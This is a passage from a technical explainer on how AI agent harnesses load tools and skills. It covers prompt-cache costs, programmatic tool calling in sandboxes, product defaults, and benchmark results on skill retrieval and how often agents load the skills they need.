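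Where a new tool definition goes in the prompt therefore affects the price. Anthropic places tool definitions first, then the system prompt, then the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*, changing a tool definition there invalidates the cache for everything after it. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), a study of caching in long agent tasks, notes that for this reason, earlier methods of changing an agent's tools between requests could prevent caching.

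Tool search avoids the problem by putting new definitions at the end. Consider a 60,000-token prompt that is already in the cache, and a new definition of 800 tokens. If the harness inserts the definition into the list at the top, the provider charges the full price for 60,800 tokens. If it appends the definition to the conversation, the provider charges one-tenth for the first 60,000, so the request costs as much as 6,800 uncached tokens. (This leaves out any charge for writing to the cache.)

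Both Anthropic and OpenAI add discovered tools this way. But OpenAI warns that changing the set of loaded tools, such as by removing one, breaks the cache from that point in the conversation onward.

Caching also makes eager loading cheaper. After the first request, the 72,000 tokens of definitions in Anthropic's example would cost about as much as 7,200 uncached tokens, though they would still take up just as much of the context window.

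### Calling tools from a program

Tool search reduces the space taken up by tool definitions, but the result of every tool call still passes through the model. Anthropic gives the example of a manager who asks which team members exceeded their travel budget. For a team of 20, the model makes 20 calls for expenses, receives more than 2,000 items, and has to add them up.

A second design lets the model write a program that calls the tools. Cloudflare calls its version "Code Mode", and Anthropic offers programmatic tool calling. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The harness presents the connected servers as files of code, with a function for each tool. The agent searches the files and reads only the definitions it needs. It then writes a single program, which runs outside the model's context, and only the final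 output returns to the model. If the program fails, the model reads the error and writes a new version.

In the travel example, the program fetches the expenses, adds them up for each person, compares each total with the right budget and prints the names of the two or three people who exceeded it. The expense items stay out of the context, just as the web pages did when the deploy skill's `check_site.py` fetched them.

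Anthropic reports that on complex research tasks this cut average token use by 37 percent, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose on two sets of tests, from 25.6 to 28.5 percent and from 46.5 to 51.2 percent.

Rai found larger savings in a more controlled comparison. Three open-weight models attempted 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools, either by calling the tools directly or by writing programs:

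| Model | Success, direct calls | Success, programs | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86% | 99% | 84% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87% | 89% | 70% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36% | 56% | 90% |

Gemma's gain in success was too small to distinguish from chance. Rai committed to the main comparisons before running them, which rules out picking the best-looking result afterwards. However, the tasks came from only 21 templates, and the simulated tools responded instantly. Real services might give different results.

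The program design still depends on search when the catalogue is large. Rai's agents had one tool to find functions and another to run programs. In the ten-task trial with 2,000 tools, Qwen completed nine tasks this way, using about 12,000 tokens per task. The full set of tool definitions didn't fit in the context window.

A model also needs to know what each function returns before it can write code to handle the result. Rai's function descriptions included notes on this, such as whether the result was a list and which fields it had. Without the notes, Gemma's success rate fell from 89 to 66 percent and Nemotron's from 56 to 16 percent, both below their results with direct calls, while Qwen's barely changed. Ordinary tool definitions focus on inputs, so a team that switches from direct calls to programs may have to document the outputs too.

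Programs also work poorly when the next step depends on judgement. Felendler and colleagues ran 34 tasks with three now-old OpenAI models and found that programs used fewer tokens and less time than direct calls, with similar quality on most tasks. But on some tasks involving three servers, the program left out a condition, and an agent working step by step could have noticed and corrected the omission. Direct calls were better suited to tasks such as deciding which of many discussion posts are relevant.

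The main practical requirement is that the harness run the model's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach and how long it can run. Without these limits, a program might delete files, send private data over the network or run forever. Setting up and maintaining a sandbox takes work that ordinary tool calls don't require.

A sandbox doesn't replace permission rules. If the program can use a tool that sends email, the sandbox won't stop it from sending the wrong email to 500 people. In Anthropic's version, developers choose which tools programs may call, and each call goes back to the application labeled as coming from a program. The harness can then check the call like any other. If a harness asks a person to approve only the program as a whole, that person has to work out from the code what the program will do.

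### Defaults in Copilot CLI and OpenAI's APIs

GitHub turns on tool search by default in Copilot CLI, its coding agent for the terminal, for supported Claude and GPT models. At each user prompt, the program counts the available tools and loads them all if there are fewer than roughly 30. Above that number, it loads its built-in tools for tasks such as editing files and defers most of the rest, though the model still sees that the deferred tools exist and roughly what they do.

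OpenAI has different defaults for its two developer interfaces:

| Product | Default | How to keep a tool loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI | Tool search turns on at roughly 30 tools | Set the server's `deferTools` to `never` |
| OpenAI Responses API | All tools load at the start unless the developer adds `tool_search` and marks tools to defer | Leave the tool unmarked |
| OpenAI Agents API | MCP tools are deferred automatically where supported, but other functions load at the start | Leave the function unmarked |

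OpenAI recommends organising tools into groups, which it calls namespaces. The model sees each group's name and description at the start and requests the whole group when it needs a tool from it, which is closer to choosing from a catalogue than to writing a search query. In OpenAI's example, a model asked to list a customer's open orders loads the group `crm`, which holds tools for customer records.

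Putting 1,000 tools into 100 groups, with 50 tokens per description, cuts the descriptions in the model's starting context from about 50,000 tokens to about 5,000. If a developer defers a function without putting it in a group, the starting context still includes its name and description, but not its input schema.

Applications can also run the search themselves, which is useful when the right tools depend on information that OpenAI doesn't have, such as which customer is using the application.

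Defaults change quickly. Vaughan reported in March 2026 that Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, still loaded every MCP definition at the start. By September, *Harness Engineering* found that Codex CLI deferred them by default.

### When to load every tool at the start

A search adds at least one exchange with the model before the agent can use a tool, and the model has to process the conversation again. With a small catalogue, this can use more tokens than it saves. Suppose an agent has eight tools whose definitions take up 200 tokens each, or 1,600 tokens. A 500-token search tool and three loaded definitions would take up 1,100 tokens, saving 500 per request. If the extra exchange processes 20,000 tokens, the agent would need 40 later requests to recover them, ignoring caching.

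Anthropic's threshold for using search is about ten tools, though it recommends loading everything when the agent uses every tool in every request or when the definitions are very short. Microsoft suggests trying search at 10 to 15 tools, while Copilot CLI switches to it at about 30. Hermes, another agent, switches when its external tool definitions would exceed 10 percent of the context window. None of these companies or projects has published a test showing that its threshold is right. Token use is probably a better guide than the number of tools.

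Frequent use is another reason to keep a tool loaded. Anthropic advises keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded and deferring the others, and Foundry automatically keeps a user's most-used tools visible. OpenAI generally recommends against mixing loaded and deferred functions in its Agents API and suggests comparing accuracy, token use and speed on typical requests.

A rarely used tool may also be too important to leave to a search. Microsoft's examples of rare but high-stakes jobs include replacing a password or other credential and recovering from a failed deployment. Deferring the recovery tool saves a few hundred tokens, but that isn't worth it if the search misses the tool while the website is down.

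## What happens as the library of skills grows?

Installing a skill only requires copying a folder, so a library can easily reach dozens or hundreds of skills. Progressive disclosure keeps their instructions out of the context, but every skill still adds a description to the catalogue. In 2026, researchers tested how much context this saves as a library grows, and whether the model still loads the right skill.

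### Eager loading and progressive disclosure, from 5 to 100 skills

Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, compared the two approaches in a small controlled test, reported in *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The test used libraries of 5, 20, 50 and 100 skills, with a random code hidden in the body of each skill. Each task named a subject, such as travel, and asked for the code from the matching skill. The model could give the right code only if the harness had loaded that skill's body.

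In the runs with progressive disclosure, the model had to name one skill for the harness to load. The 24 tasks relied on the same five skills at every library size. The other skills were distractors, available but wrong for the task. Each row of the table compares 72 runs of each approach, three per task.

| Model | Skills | Success, eager | Success, progressive | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
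| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 100% | 100% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 17% | 100% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 40% | 67% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 0% | 100% | n/a |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 68% | 38% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 29% | 64% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 0% | 79% | n/a |
| Qwen3-14B | 5 | 100% | 100% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 42% | 96% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 13% | 72% | 81.7% |
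| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 0% | 100% | n/a |

The largest reduction in token use was 81.7 percent, for Qwen3-14B with 50 skills, from an average of 14,875 tokens per task to 2,719. These totals include the extra call in which the model requests a skill. That call also takes time. With 50 skills, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.01 seconds per task with progressive disclosure, 15 percent longer than the 1.75 seconds with eager loading. This difference in time narrowed as the library grew.

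Every eager run with 100 skills failed because the prompt overflowed the 32,000-token context window. Each added skill took up about 294 tokens, so 100 skills would bring the prompt to nearly 30,000, and the model also needs room to reply. The zeros in the table are therefore due to the window size and are little evidence of how well a model can choose among 100 skills. A 200,000-token window could have held them all.

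The results at 20 and 50 skills are more informative because the whole prompt fit in the context window. With eager loading, Qwen3-14B's success rate fell to 13 percent at 50 skills, even though the prompt filled less than half the window. The main error was naming the wrong skill.

Progressive disclosure did worse than eager loading in one case. With 20 skills, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 38 percent of runs with progressive disclosure and 68 percent with eager loading. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why. It may be because the model had to choose a skill from its description, whereas with eager loading it could compare the full instructions. But the same model's success with progressive disclosure rose to 64 percent at 50 skills and 79 percent at 100, so the number of distractors can't fully explain the poor result. The particular distractors in the 20-skill library may have mattered more.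 Only five skills were correct across all the tasks, so one misleading description could make about a fifth of the runs fail.

The models were small and old, and returning a code is easier than following a procedure. The skills were also very short, and eager loading would run out of space much sooner if their bodies were near the specification's recommended maximum.

Progressive disclosure slows the growth in token use but doesn't stop it. For Qwen3-14B, each additional skill added about 39 tokens per task. At that rate, a library of 10,000 skills would add about 390,000 tokens to a task that used only one.

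### A longer catalogue makes loading less likely

*SKILLBROWSER* (Ye, Jiang and Guo, 2026) tested how the number of skill descriptions shown to a model affects its performance, keeping the tasks, the model and the right skill the same. On a set of medical calculations, Qwen3-8B loaded the right skill 76.1 percent of the time when it saw 4 descriptions and 48.7 percent when it saw 32. Its share of correct answers fell from 68.6 to 58.6 percent. On TheoremQA, a set of questions that each call for a theorem or formula, Qwen3.6-Plus, a stronger model, loaded the right skill 71.2 percent of the time with 4 descriptions and 7.1 percent with 512.

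These figures seem to conflict with another result in the same paper. In a library of 16 skills, Qwen3.6-Plus loaded the right TheoremQA skill 99.5 percent of the time, and Qwen3-8B loaded the right medical skill every time. Adding 12 wrong options shouldn't make a choice easier, so the two tests must have measured different things. Ye and colleagues still call both results the "gold-skill loading rate", where "gold" means the right answer in a benchmark.

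They don't reconcile the two results, but their wording suggests an explanation. They describe the 16-skill test as an identification test, so the model may only have had to pick the skill that fitted. The other test used ordinary progressive disclosure, which lets a model answer without loading a skill. A model could recognise the right skill nearly every time and still rarely load it.

*Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (Su, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports other experiments that fit this reading. Six models were given 50 candidate skills per task. In one condition the model had to pick a skill, and in another it could decide whether to load any. All six did better when they had to pick. Llama-3.3-70B answered 59.2 percent of tasks correctly when it had to pick, 48.5 percent when loading was optional, and 47.8 percent with no skills. When loading was optional, it loaded a skill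 for only 11.1 percent of tasks. Su and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 only with optional loading, and it loaded a skill for just 36.6 percent of the tasks where the right one was among the 50.

*Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in Claude Code with 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills installed, always including the right one. The models, especially the weaker ones, loaded the right skill less often with 10 skills than with 1, but the rate changed little between 10 and 30. In the larger libraries, the models loaded a wrong skill in at most a few percent of runs. In nearly all the other failures, they loaded no skill.

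The fall to 7.1 percent probably means that Qwen3.6-Plus mostly stopped loading skills, not that it kept loading the wrong ones. This may have done little harm on TheoremQA. Elsewhere in the paper, the model answered 576 of the set's 747 questions correctly both with and without the right skill, and the skill corrected only 48 wrong answers. Qwen3-8B depended on skills far more for the medical calculations, where the right skill corrected 444 of its answers out of 1,100 questions. On those calculations, a longer catalogue clearly led to more wrong answers.

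The library size at which models start to choose skills less accurately varies. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now old, chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time with up to 20 skills and about 20 percent of the time with 200. In *SkillCoach* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash began to choose less well at 26 or 27 distractors, while another model did so only at 194 or 195.

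Current products also differ from the experiment with 512 descriptions, because the catalogue limits in Claude Code and Codex would normally shorten or drop descriptions long before a model saw 512 of them in full. A model with that many skills would therefore have a long list to read and less information about each skill.

### Retrieving skills from the user's request

A harness can avoid a long catalogue by searching the library and showing the model only the best matches. The simplest version searches once, before the model starts work, using the user's request as the query. The search methods are the same as those used for tools.

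Su and colleagues built a benchmark called SRA-Bench to test this, using 5,400 tasks from six existing test sets. They prepared 636 skills for these tasks by having people revise drafts written by a language model, then mixed these skills with 25,626 others from the web. The table shows how often a search found the right skill in four of the test sets. The last column gives the results after Qwen3-32B reordered the 50 best keyword matches.

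| Test set | Keywords: first result | Keywords: top ten | Embeddings: first result | Embeddings: top ten | Reordered by a model: first result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA (theorems) | 57.2% | 80.7% | 66.8% | 86.1% | 77.4% |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | 29.3% | 69.2% | 41.4% | 70.1% | 91.2% |
| ToolQA (questions that need tools) | 7.0% | 55.1% | 32.2% | 83.4% | 43.7% |
| LogicBench (deduction) | 12.0% | 36.1% | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.4% |

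The results vary so much because a request often describes a situation without naming the method it calls for. One LogicBench question is about whether a man called Mike takes a break from work. The right skill is "Bidirectional Dilemma", a pattern of logical inference, but nothing in the question resembles that name. A medical question may include the name of the equation among several hundred words of patient notes. A language model can pick out that name, which may be why reordering helped so much there. But it can't recover a skill that the keyword search left out of its first 50 results.

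A wrong result can make the agent worse than it would be without help. When the harness inserted the first keyword result for every LogicBench task, Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 72.8 percent. Across all six test sets, though, retrieval helped:

| Qwen3-235B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No skills | 53.3% |
| First keyword result inserted in full | 56.2% |
| 50 results shown, loading optional | 59.9% |
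| 50 results shown, model must pick one | 62.8% |
| Right skill supplied | 67.5% |

If the first search result is wrong, inserting several results in full doesn't solve the problem. Su and colleagues tried inserting up to eight skills, and accuracy typically improved with the first few and then declined as the instructions interfered with one another. Accuracy was steadier when the model was given only names and descriptions and could choose which skills to load. Retrieval and progressive disclosure therefore work well together. A search can cut 26,262 skills to 50, and the model can then choose from a manageable catalogue.

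### Ranking skills by their full instructions

A search program can read a skill's whole body without using any of the model's context. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRouter*, tested how much this helps on a pool of about 80,000 skills and 75 tasks. They measured how often a skill that the task needed came first in the results:

| Search method | Name and description only | With the body |
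|---|---|---|
| Small embedding model | 18.7% | 56.0% |
| Large embedding model | 25.3% | 64.0% |
| Large embedding model, then a large reranker | 24.0% | 68.0% |

Leaving out the skill's body lowered scores by 37 to 44 percentage points. The median description in the pool had 21 words, while the median body had 704. In a pool this large, many short descriptions sound alike. For example, one task needs `speech-to-text`, which transcribes recordings on the user's own computer and adds timestamps, but the pool also contains `audio-transcriber`, which sends files to a cloud service.

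Better descriptions could close part of the gap. Zheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite the descriptions of the right skills after reading their bodies, but without seeing the tasks. Depending on the search system, a right skill then ranked first 53 to 61 percent of the time, up from 24 to 27 percent. Searching the bodies directly gave 64 to 74 percent. The test somewhat favored the rewritten descriptions, because the competing skills kept their old ones. Still, the results suggest that many skill descriptions omit details that would distinguish the skill from others.

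SkillRouter, the search system that Zheng and colleagues built, works in two stages:

1. An embedding model finds the 20 skills closest in meaning to the task.
2. A reranker, which is a model that reads the task and a skill together, scores each of the 20 and puts them in order.

The two models have 1.2 billion parameters in total. They rank a correct skill first 74.0 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for a system 13 times their size (the last row of the table). The median search took about half a second. However, SkillRouter's embedding model receives at most the first 2,500 characters of a skill's body and its reranker at most the first 2,000, so a detail near the end of a typical 704-word skill won't affect its rank.

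Tasks that need several skills remain difficult. SkillRouter placed all the needed skills in the top ten for only 35.3 percent of the 51 such tasks, out of 75 in total. The 74.0 percent is the share of all tasks for which the top result was any one of the needed skills.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether better search helped agents complete more tasks. Four models running in Claude Code, including Claude Opus 4.6, attempted the 75 tasks three times each. They succeeded in 14.9 percent of runs with no skills, 25.8 percent with the larger search system's first result, 27.6 percent with SkillRouter's first result and 32.7 percent with the right skills supplied. The two search systems differed by about 16 runs in 900, and Zheng and colleagues did no significance test, so SkillRouter's advantage may be chance, though its improvement over having no skills is much larger.

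A strong general model may find skills better than a small specialised one. In *SkillsVote* (2026), GPT-5.5 searched a pool of 79,141 skills and put all the needed ones in its top ten 16 percentage points more often than SkillRouter did. GPT-5.4 mini did well with small and medium pools, but its results dropped sharply at 50,000 skills.

### Letting the agent write the query

A search based on the user's initial request can miss skills that the agent needs later. Suppose the deploy skill had no rollback instructions, but the library had a separate skill for restoring an old version of a website. A search for "put the new pricing page live" might not find that skill, and nobody would know yet that the page would fail to load. If the agent could search again after the failure, it could look for a way to restore the previous version.

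SkillBrowser, the system that Ye and colleagues propose, gives the model one standing skill that explains how to search the library, instead of a catalogue. The model begins the task and, if it decides it needs a procedure, writes a query describing the capability it wants and any requirements or exclusions. A search program called SkillGrep uses both keywords and embeddings to compare the query with each skill's description, conditions of use, sample requests and instructions. The harness then adds the full text of the best matches to the context. The model's starting context stays the same size as the library grows.

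Ye and colleagues tested five models on all six parts of SRA-Bench, which gives 30 combinations of model and test set. SkillBrowser was more accurate than running SkillGrep once on the user's request in 23 of them. It also beat the method in which the model picks one skill from 50 keyword results in 21, with 4 ties. When Ye and colleagues pooled the runs, the gains were modest:

| Compared with | SkillBrowser | Other method |
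|---|---|---|
| SkillGrep on the user's request | 78.6% | 74.6% |
| Model picks one of 50 keyword results | 75.9% | 72.8% |
| Right skill supplied | 78.6% | 80.5% |

SkillBrowser's own figure varies because each comparison uses only the tasks for which both methods produced a valid result.

The largest gains came on ToolQA, where agents have to call several tools to answer a question. SkillBrowser's accuracy ranged from 43 to 61 percent across the five models, compared with 17 to 39 percent for searches based on the user's request. Those searches didn't place the right skill in the top five for any of the 100 tasks. On the full set of 1,430 ToolQA tasks, however, Su and colleagues found that an embedding search put the right skill first 32.2 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues don't explain the difference. The right skills for their 100 tasks may have been unusually hard to find by search,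 in which case the ToolQA results overstate what SkillBrowser would gain elsewhere.

Part of SkillBrowser's advantage comes from leaving skills out. In four of the test sets, Ye and colleagues looked at the tasks that a model could solve both without a skill and with the right one. Models solved 93.2 percent of these tasks when the harness always inserted the skills it retrieved, and 97.9 percent with SkillBrowser, which added skills to only 70.9 percent of the tasks. The main comparison doesn't include runs without skills, so we can't tell how much of the overall gain comes from better queries and how much from fewer unnecessary skills.

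Writing a query and reading the results takes time. Ye and colleagues measured this for GLM-5.1:

| Test set | SkillBrowser | Model picks one of 50 keyword results |
|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA | 23.4 s | 10.1 s |
| LogicBench | 42.4 s | 14.6 s |
| CHAMP (competition mathematics) | 63.4 s | 16.8 s |
| MedCalc-Bench | 31.1 s | 11.1 s |
| ToolQA | 36.9 s | 33.1 s |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 19.1 s | 7.4 s |

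The right-hand column leaves out the time for the keyword search, so the true gap is somewhat smaller. SkillBrowser used fewer tokens than the other method on three of the six test sets and more on the other three.

### When the agent doesn't search

As with tool search, the model has to realise that a search is worthwhile. Ye and colleagues examined this with tasks that each model got wrong alone but right when it had the right skill. Ideally, the agent would search every time:

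| Model | Tasks on which SkillBrowser added skills | Accuracy, SkillBrowser | Accuracy, skills always added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.9% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.3% | 76.2% | 77.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.0% | 85.3% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.3% | 46.2% | 72.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 26.2% | 74.5% |

For the last two models, an automatic search on the user's request would have worked far better on these tasks. The worst results were in logic, where GPT-5.4-mini received skills on only 3 of 70 tasks and Gemini on 3 of 71. Ye and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to search when a problem seems solvable by reasoning alone. A model that is confidently wrong about such a problem has no obvious reason to look for instructions.

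GLM-5.1 searched readily in that comparison but on only 34 of the 100 ToolQA tasks. It found the right skill each time it searched, yet it answered only 51 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 73 percent when it had the right skill from the start. Gemini searched on all 100 tasks and found the right skill on 88. It answered 61 percent correctly, close to its 70 percent with the right skill supplied. Gemini gained more from SkillBrowser because it searched every time, even though its searches were less accurate.

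Su and colleagues found a similar weakness when models could see a list of candidates. If the right skill was listed, the loading rate across eight models was 36.9 percent both for tasks that a model could solve alone and for tasks that it couldn't.

A harness could reduce this risk by searching automatically at the start, showing the model the names and descriptions of the best matches, and letting it search again later. Rai got good results from a similar arrangement for tools, but Ye and colleagues didn't test one for skills.

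*The Router Within* (2026) proposes GAVEL, a system that scores every skill in the library using the agent model's internal state as it processes a task, instead of a written query. The same model then reads the top-scoring skills in full, one at a time, outside the agent's working context. Only the chosen skill enters that context. The method requires access to the model's internal states, which companies that sell models through an API don't normally provide.

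## How often do agents miss a skill they need?

An agent can have the right skill in its catalogue and still not load it. The effect on its work depends on how much the skill would have helped, which is easiest to measure when a person has picked the skills.

### What hand-picked skills add

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 87 tasks from eight fields, including natural science, finance and software engineering. They estimate that 81 would take a human specialist at least an hour. Each agent attempted every task three times without skills and three times with skills that people had chosen for that kind of work, and a program checked the results.

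Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

A strong agent has fewer failures left to fix, so Li and colleagues also report a normalised gain:

g = (success with skills − success without) / (1 − success without)

GPT-5.5 in Codex went from 46.8 to 66.5 percent, so g = 0.197 / 0.532, or 37 percent, which means the skills eliminated a little over a third of its failures. The average g across the 18 combinations was 25.5 percent.

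Skills helped most in natural science, where success rose by 28.8 percentage points, and less in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7). Li and colleagues suggest that models already learn many programming and mathematical procedures in training. On one network intrusion task, skills raised the success rate from zero to 81.5 percent.

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or 4 of the 54 runs per task, so chance may explain some of the 13. But the records of these runs show how a skill can do harm. Some skills prescribed a much heavier procedure than the task needed or replaced a better approach the agent would have taken by default. Others led the agent to use software it couldn't debug.

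Longer skills also seemed to help less. Scores rose 21.5 points on tasks with skills of standard length, but 0.7 points on tasks with the most exhaustive documentation. These were different tasks, so length may not be the whole cause.

### How often agents load hand-picked skills

Even in this test, the agents had to load the skills themselves. The harness made the skills available in the usual way, but the task instructions never named them. Li and colleagues therefore recorded the invocation rate, the share of runs in which the agent uses an available, relevant skill. They counted a run if the agent opened at least one of the task's skills.

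In total, agents used the hand-picked skills in 3,410 of 4,695 runs (73 percent) and ignored them in the other 27 percent. The usage rate ranged from 46.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands, an open-source harness, to 99.2 percent for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

Li and colleagues conclude that finding skills is usually not the bottleneck, because many runs failed after the agent had loaded one. That is clearly true of GPT-5.5 in Codex, which loaded a skill in 259 of 261 runs and still failed a third of them. It is less convincing for Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands, which loaded a skill in 141 of 261 runs. Gemini succeeded in 68.7 percent of those runs. Its overall score implies that it succeeded in about 34 percent of the other 120, close to the 33.8 percent it scored with no skills available.

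We can't assume that loading a skill would have doubled Gemini's success rate in those 120 runs, because agents don't skip skills at random. The same calculation for Kimi K2.6 gives a success rate of about 50 percent in the runs where it loaded nothing, far above the 33.4 percent it achieved when no skills were available. Kimi probably skipped skills mostly on tasks it could do anyway. If so, skipping them lowered its success rate only slightly.

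### From forced use to an open search

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that the benchmark's skills fit its tasks too closely. One task asks the agent to identify the days on which rivers flooded at certain measuring stations, and the three skills supplied with it are together nearly a complete solution. The first explains how to download the water levels, the second gives the web address of the official flood thresholds, and the third has code for counting flood days.

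Li and colleagues prohibit skills that contain a task's answers, file names or exact commands, and they check for these automatically. The flood skills could meet that rule and still suit the task far better than any skill a user is likely to have installed.

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published a test with increasingly realistic conditions. They used 84 of the benchmark's tasks, ran each one three times per condition, and used a pool of 34,198 skills from public repositories. The table shows the success rates of two of the three models they tested.

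| Skills available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Hand-picked, loading optional | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Hand-picked plus distractors, loading optional | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Five results from a search of the pool, with the hand-picked skills added to it | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Five results from a search of the pool without them | 38.4% | 19.7% |
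| None | 35.4% | 20.5% |

When Claude was forced to load skills, they raised its success rate by 20 points. When it had to search for skills and choose among them, they raised it by only 4.7 points, less than a quarter as much. Making loading optional accounted for 4.2 points of this 15.3-point drop. That is about 11 of 252 runs and could easily be chance, but the full drop is much less likely to be.

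Missed skills explain part of the fall. When loading was optional, Claude loaded at least one skill in 62 percent of runs and all the hand-picked ones in 49 percent. With distractors added, it loaded all the hand-picked ones in only 31 percent. Even then, the catalogue normally held five skills, so its length is unlikely to explain the misses.

Qwen lost 9.6 points when loading became optional, more than twice Claude's loss. Qwen's score then rose slightly when Liu and colleagues added distractors, but the increase amounts to about five runs and is probably due to chance.

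The third model, Kimi K2.5, scored 38.5 percent with forced use and 38.9 percent when loading was optional. It loaded a skill in 86 percent of the optional runs, so forcing it could prevent only a few misses. Liu and colleagues also conclude that an agent must make good use of what it loads, and Kimi failed most tasks even with every skill in its context. When it had to search for skills, its success rate fell to 33.5 percent.

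When the pool lacked the hand-picked skills, Claude loaded a skill in only 16 percent of runs. It may have been right to load so few, since few of the remaining skills fitted the tasks. Kimi and Qwen loaded skills in 38 and 55 percent of runs, and both scored slightly lower than with no skills. Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant skills misled these weaker models, but the differences are only about five runs for Kimi and two for Qwen.

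### Better searches and rewritten skills

An agent can't load a skill that its search didn't return. Liu and colleagues measured the share of hand-picked skills that appeared in the results when Claude Opus 4.6 searched the pool in Claude Code:

| Search method | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One embedding search on the task description | 38.1% | 47.0% | 52.3% |
| Agent writes keyword queries | 24.1% | 26.6% | 27.5% |
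| Agent writes embedding queries | 56.8% | 63.1% | 66.5% |
| Agent uses both, on names and descriptions | 57.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Agent uses both, with skill bodies included | 57.3% | 65.5% | 68.3% |

Agents found many more of the right skills when they wrote and revised their own embedding queries than when they relied on a single search using the task description. The best method still left about a third of the right skills out of the top five. Including the skill bodies added at most two points, whereas Zheng and colleagues found a difference of 37 to 44 points. The agent may have made up for much of what the descriptions left out by inspecting the results and searching again.

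Liu and colleagues also had agents rewrite the skills they found. The agent first read the task and the retrieved skills, attempted a solution, and judged its own work without seeing the official tests. It then wrote a new set of skills for that task, keeping what had been useful, and started again.

In one task, the agent had to divide a neural network's calculations among several processors. It found two partly relevant skills but loaded only one, which didn't explain how to pass gradients (the signals a network learns from) between processors. Its solution failed with more than one processor. When the agent rewrote the skills, it combined the two into one that covered the missing step, and its new solution passed every test.

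The next table shows success rates before and after rewriting. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 command-line tasks with no hand-picked skills.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, hand-picked skills in the pool | 40.1% → 48.2% | 33.5% → 26.7% | 26.7% → 30.8% |
| SkillsBench, hand-picked skills removed | 38.4% → 37.9% | 19.8% → 23.1% | 19.7% → 21.5% |
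| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.4% → 65.5% | 50.6% → 56.2% | 44.2% → 49.1% |

In the first row, Claude recovered most of the performance it had lost by having to search for skills, and the share of runs in which it loaded a skill rose from 44 to 72 percent. A skill written for the task is easier to recognise as relevant. However, the agent had already attempted the task once, which may account for some of the improvement and adds to the cost of every task.

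Loading skills more often does not always improve results. Kimi loaded a skill in 95 percent of runs after rewriting, up from 70 percent, but its success rate fell by 6.8 percentage points. Liu and colleagues think Kimi misjudged which skills had been useful.

Rewriting helped little when the search had found no suitable skills to start from (second row). When the agent instead improved each skill without seeing the task, which takes less compute, Claude's score in the first row rose only from 40.1 to 42.0 percent.

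### Vercel's test of a skill against an index

Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, reported an even lower invocation rate in *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* (January 2026). The company tested agents on coding tasks that needed Next.js 16 features too new to be in the models' training data. One version of the agent had a skill containing the documentation. Another had an index of the same documentation in AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that many harnesses load into context in every session.

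| Setup | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Skill, loading optional | 53% |
| Skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% |

By default, the agent did not use the skill in 56 percent of cases, and the skill produced no overall improvement. The agent invoked the skill in at least 95 percent of cases after an instruction to use it was added to AGENTS.md.

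The wording of that instruction mattered. When told that it must invoke the skill, the agent read the documentation first and paid too little attention to the existing project. In one test, it wrote the new page correctly but left out a required change to a configuration file. It got both the page and the configuration change right when instructed to explore the project before invoking the skill.

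Vercel doesn't give the number of tests, but 19 would fit most of the results. Ten successes out of 19 is 53 percent, 15 is 79 percent, and the more detailed scores also match whole numbers out of 19. If so, the skill with instructions failed four tests that the index passed. Vercel suggests that an unused skill may distract the agent, because one of the detailed scores fell from 63 to 58 percent, but with 19 tests that is a difference of one test. The 56 percent doesn't fit a count out of 19, so it may come from a larger number of runs that included retries.

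The index also used progressive disclosure, so this result doesn't show that eager loading works better. The index took up 8 kilobytes and listed the documentation files, which the agent still had to open when it needed them. The main difference was what the agent saw at the start. The index was several times longer than a skill's description can be, and it named individual files. It also included an instruction to prefer the documentation to what the agent remembered from training. The test can't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of the list.

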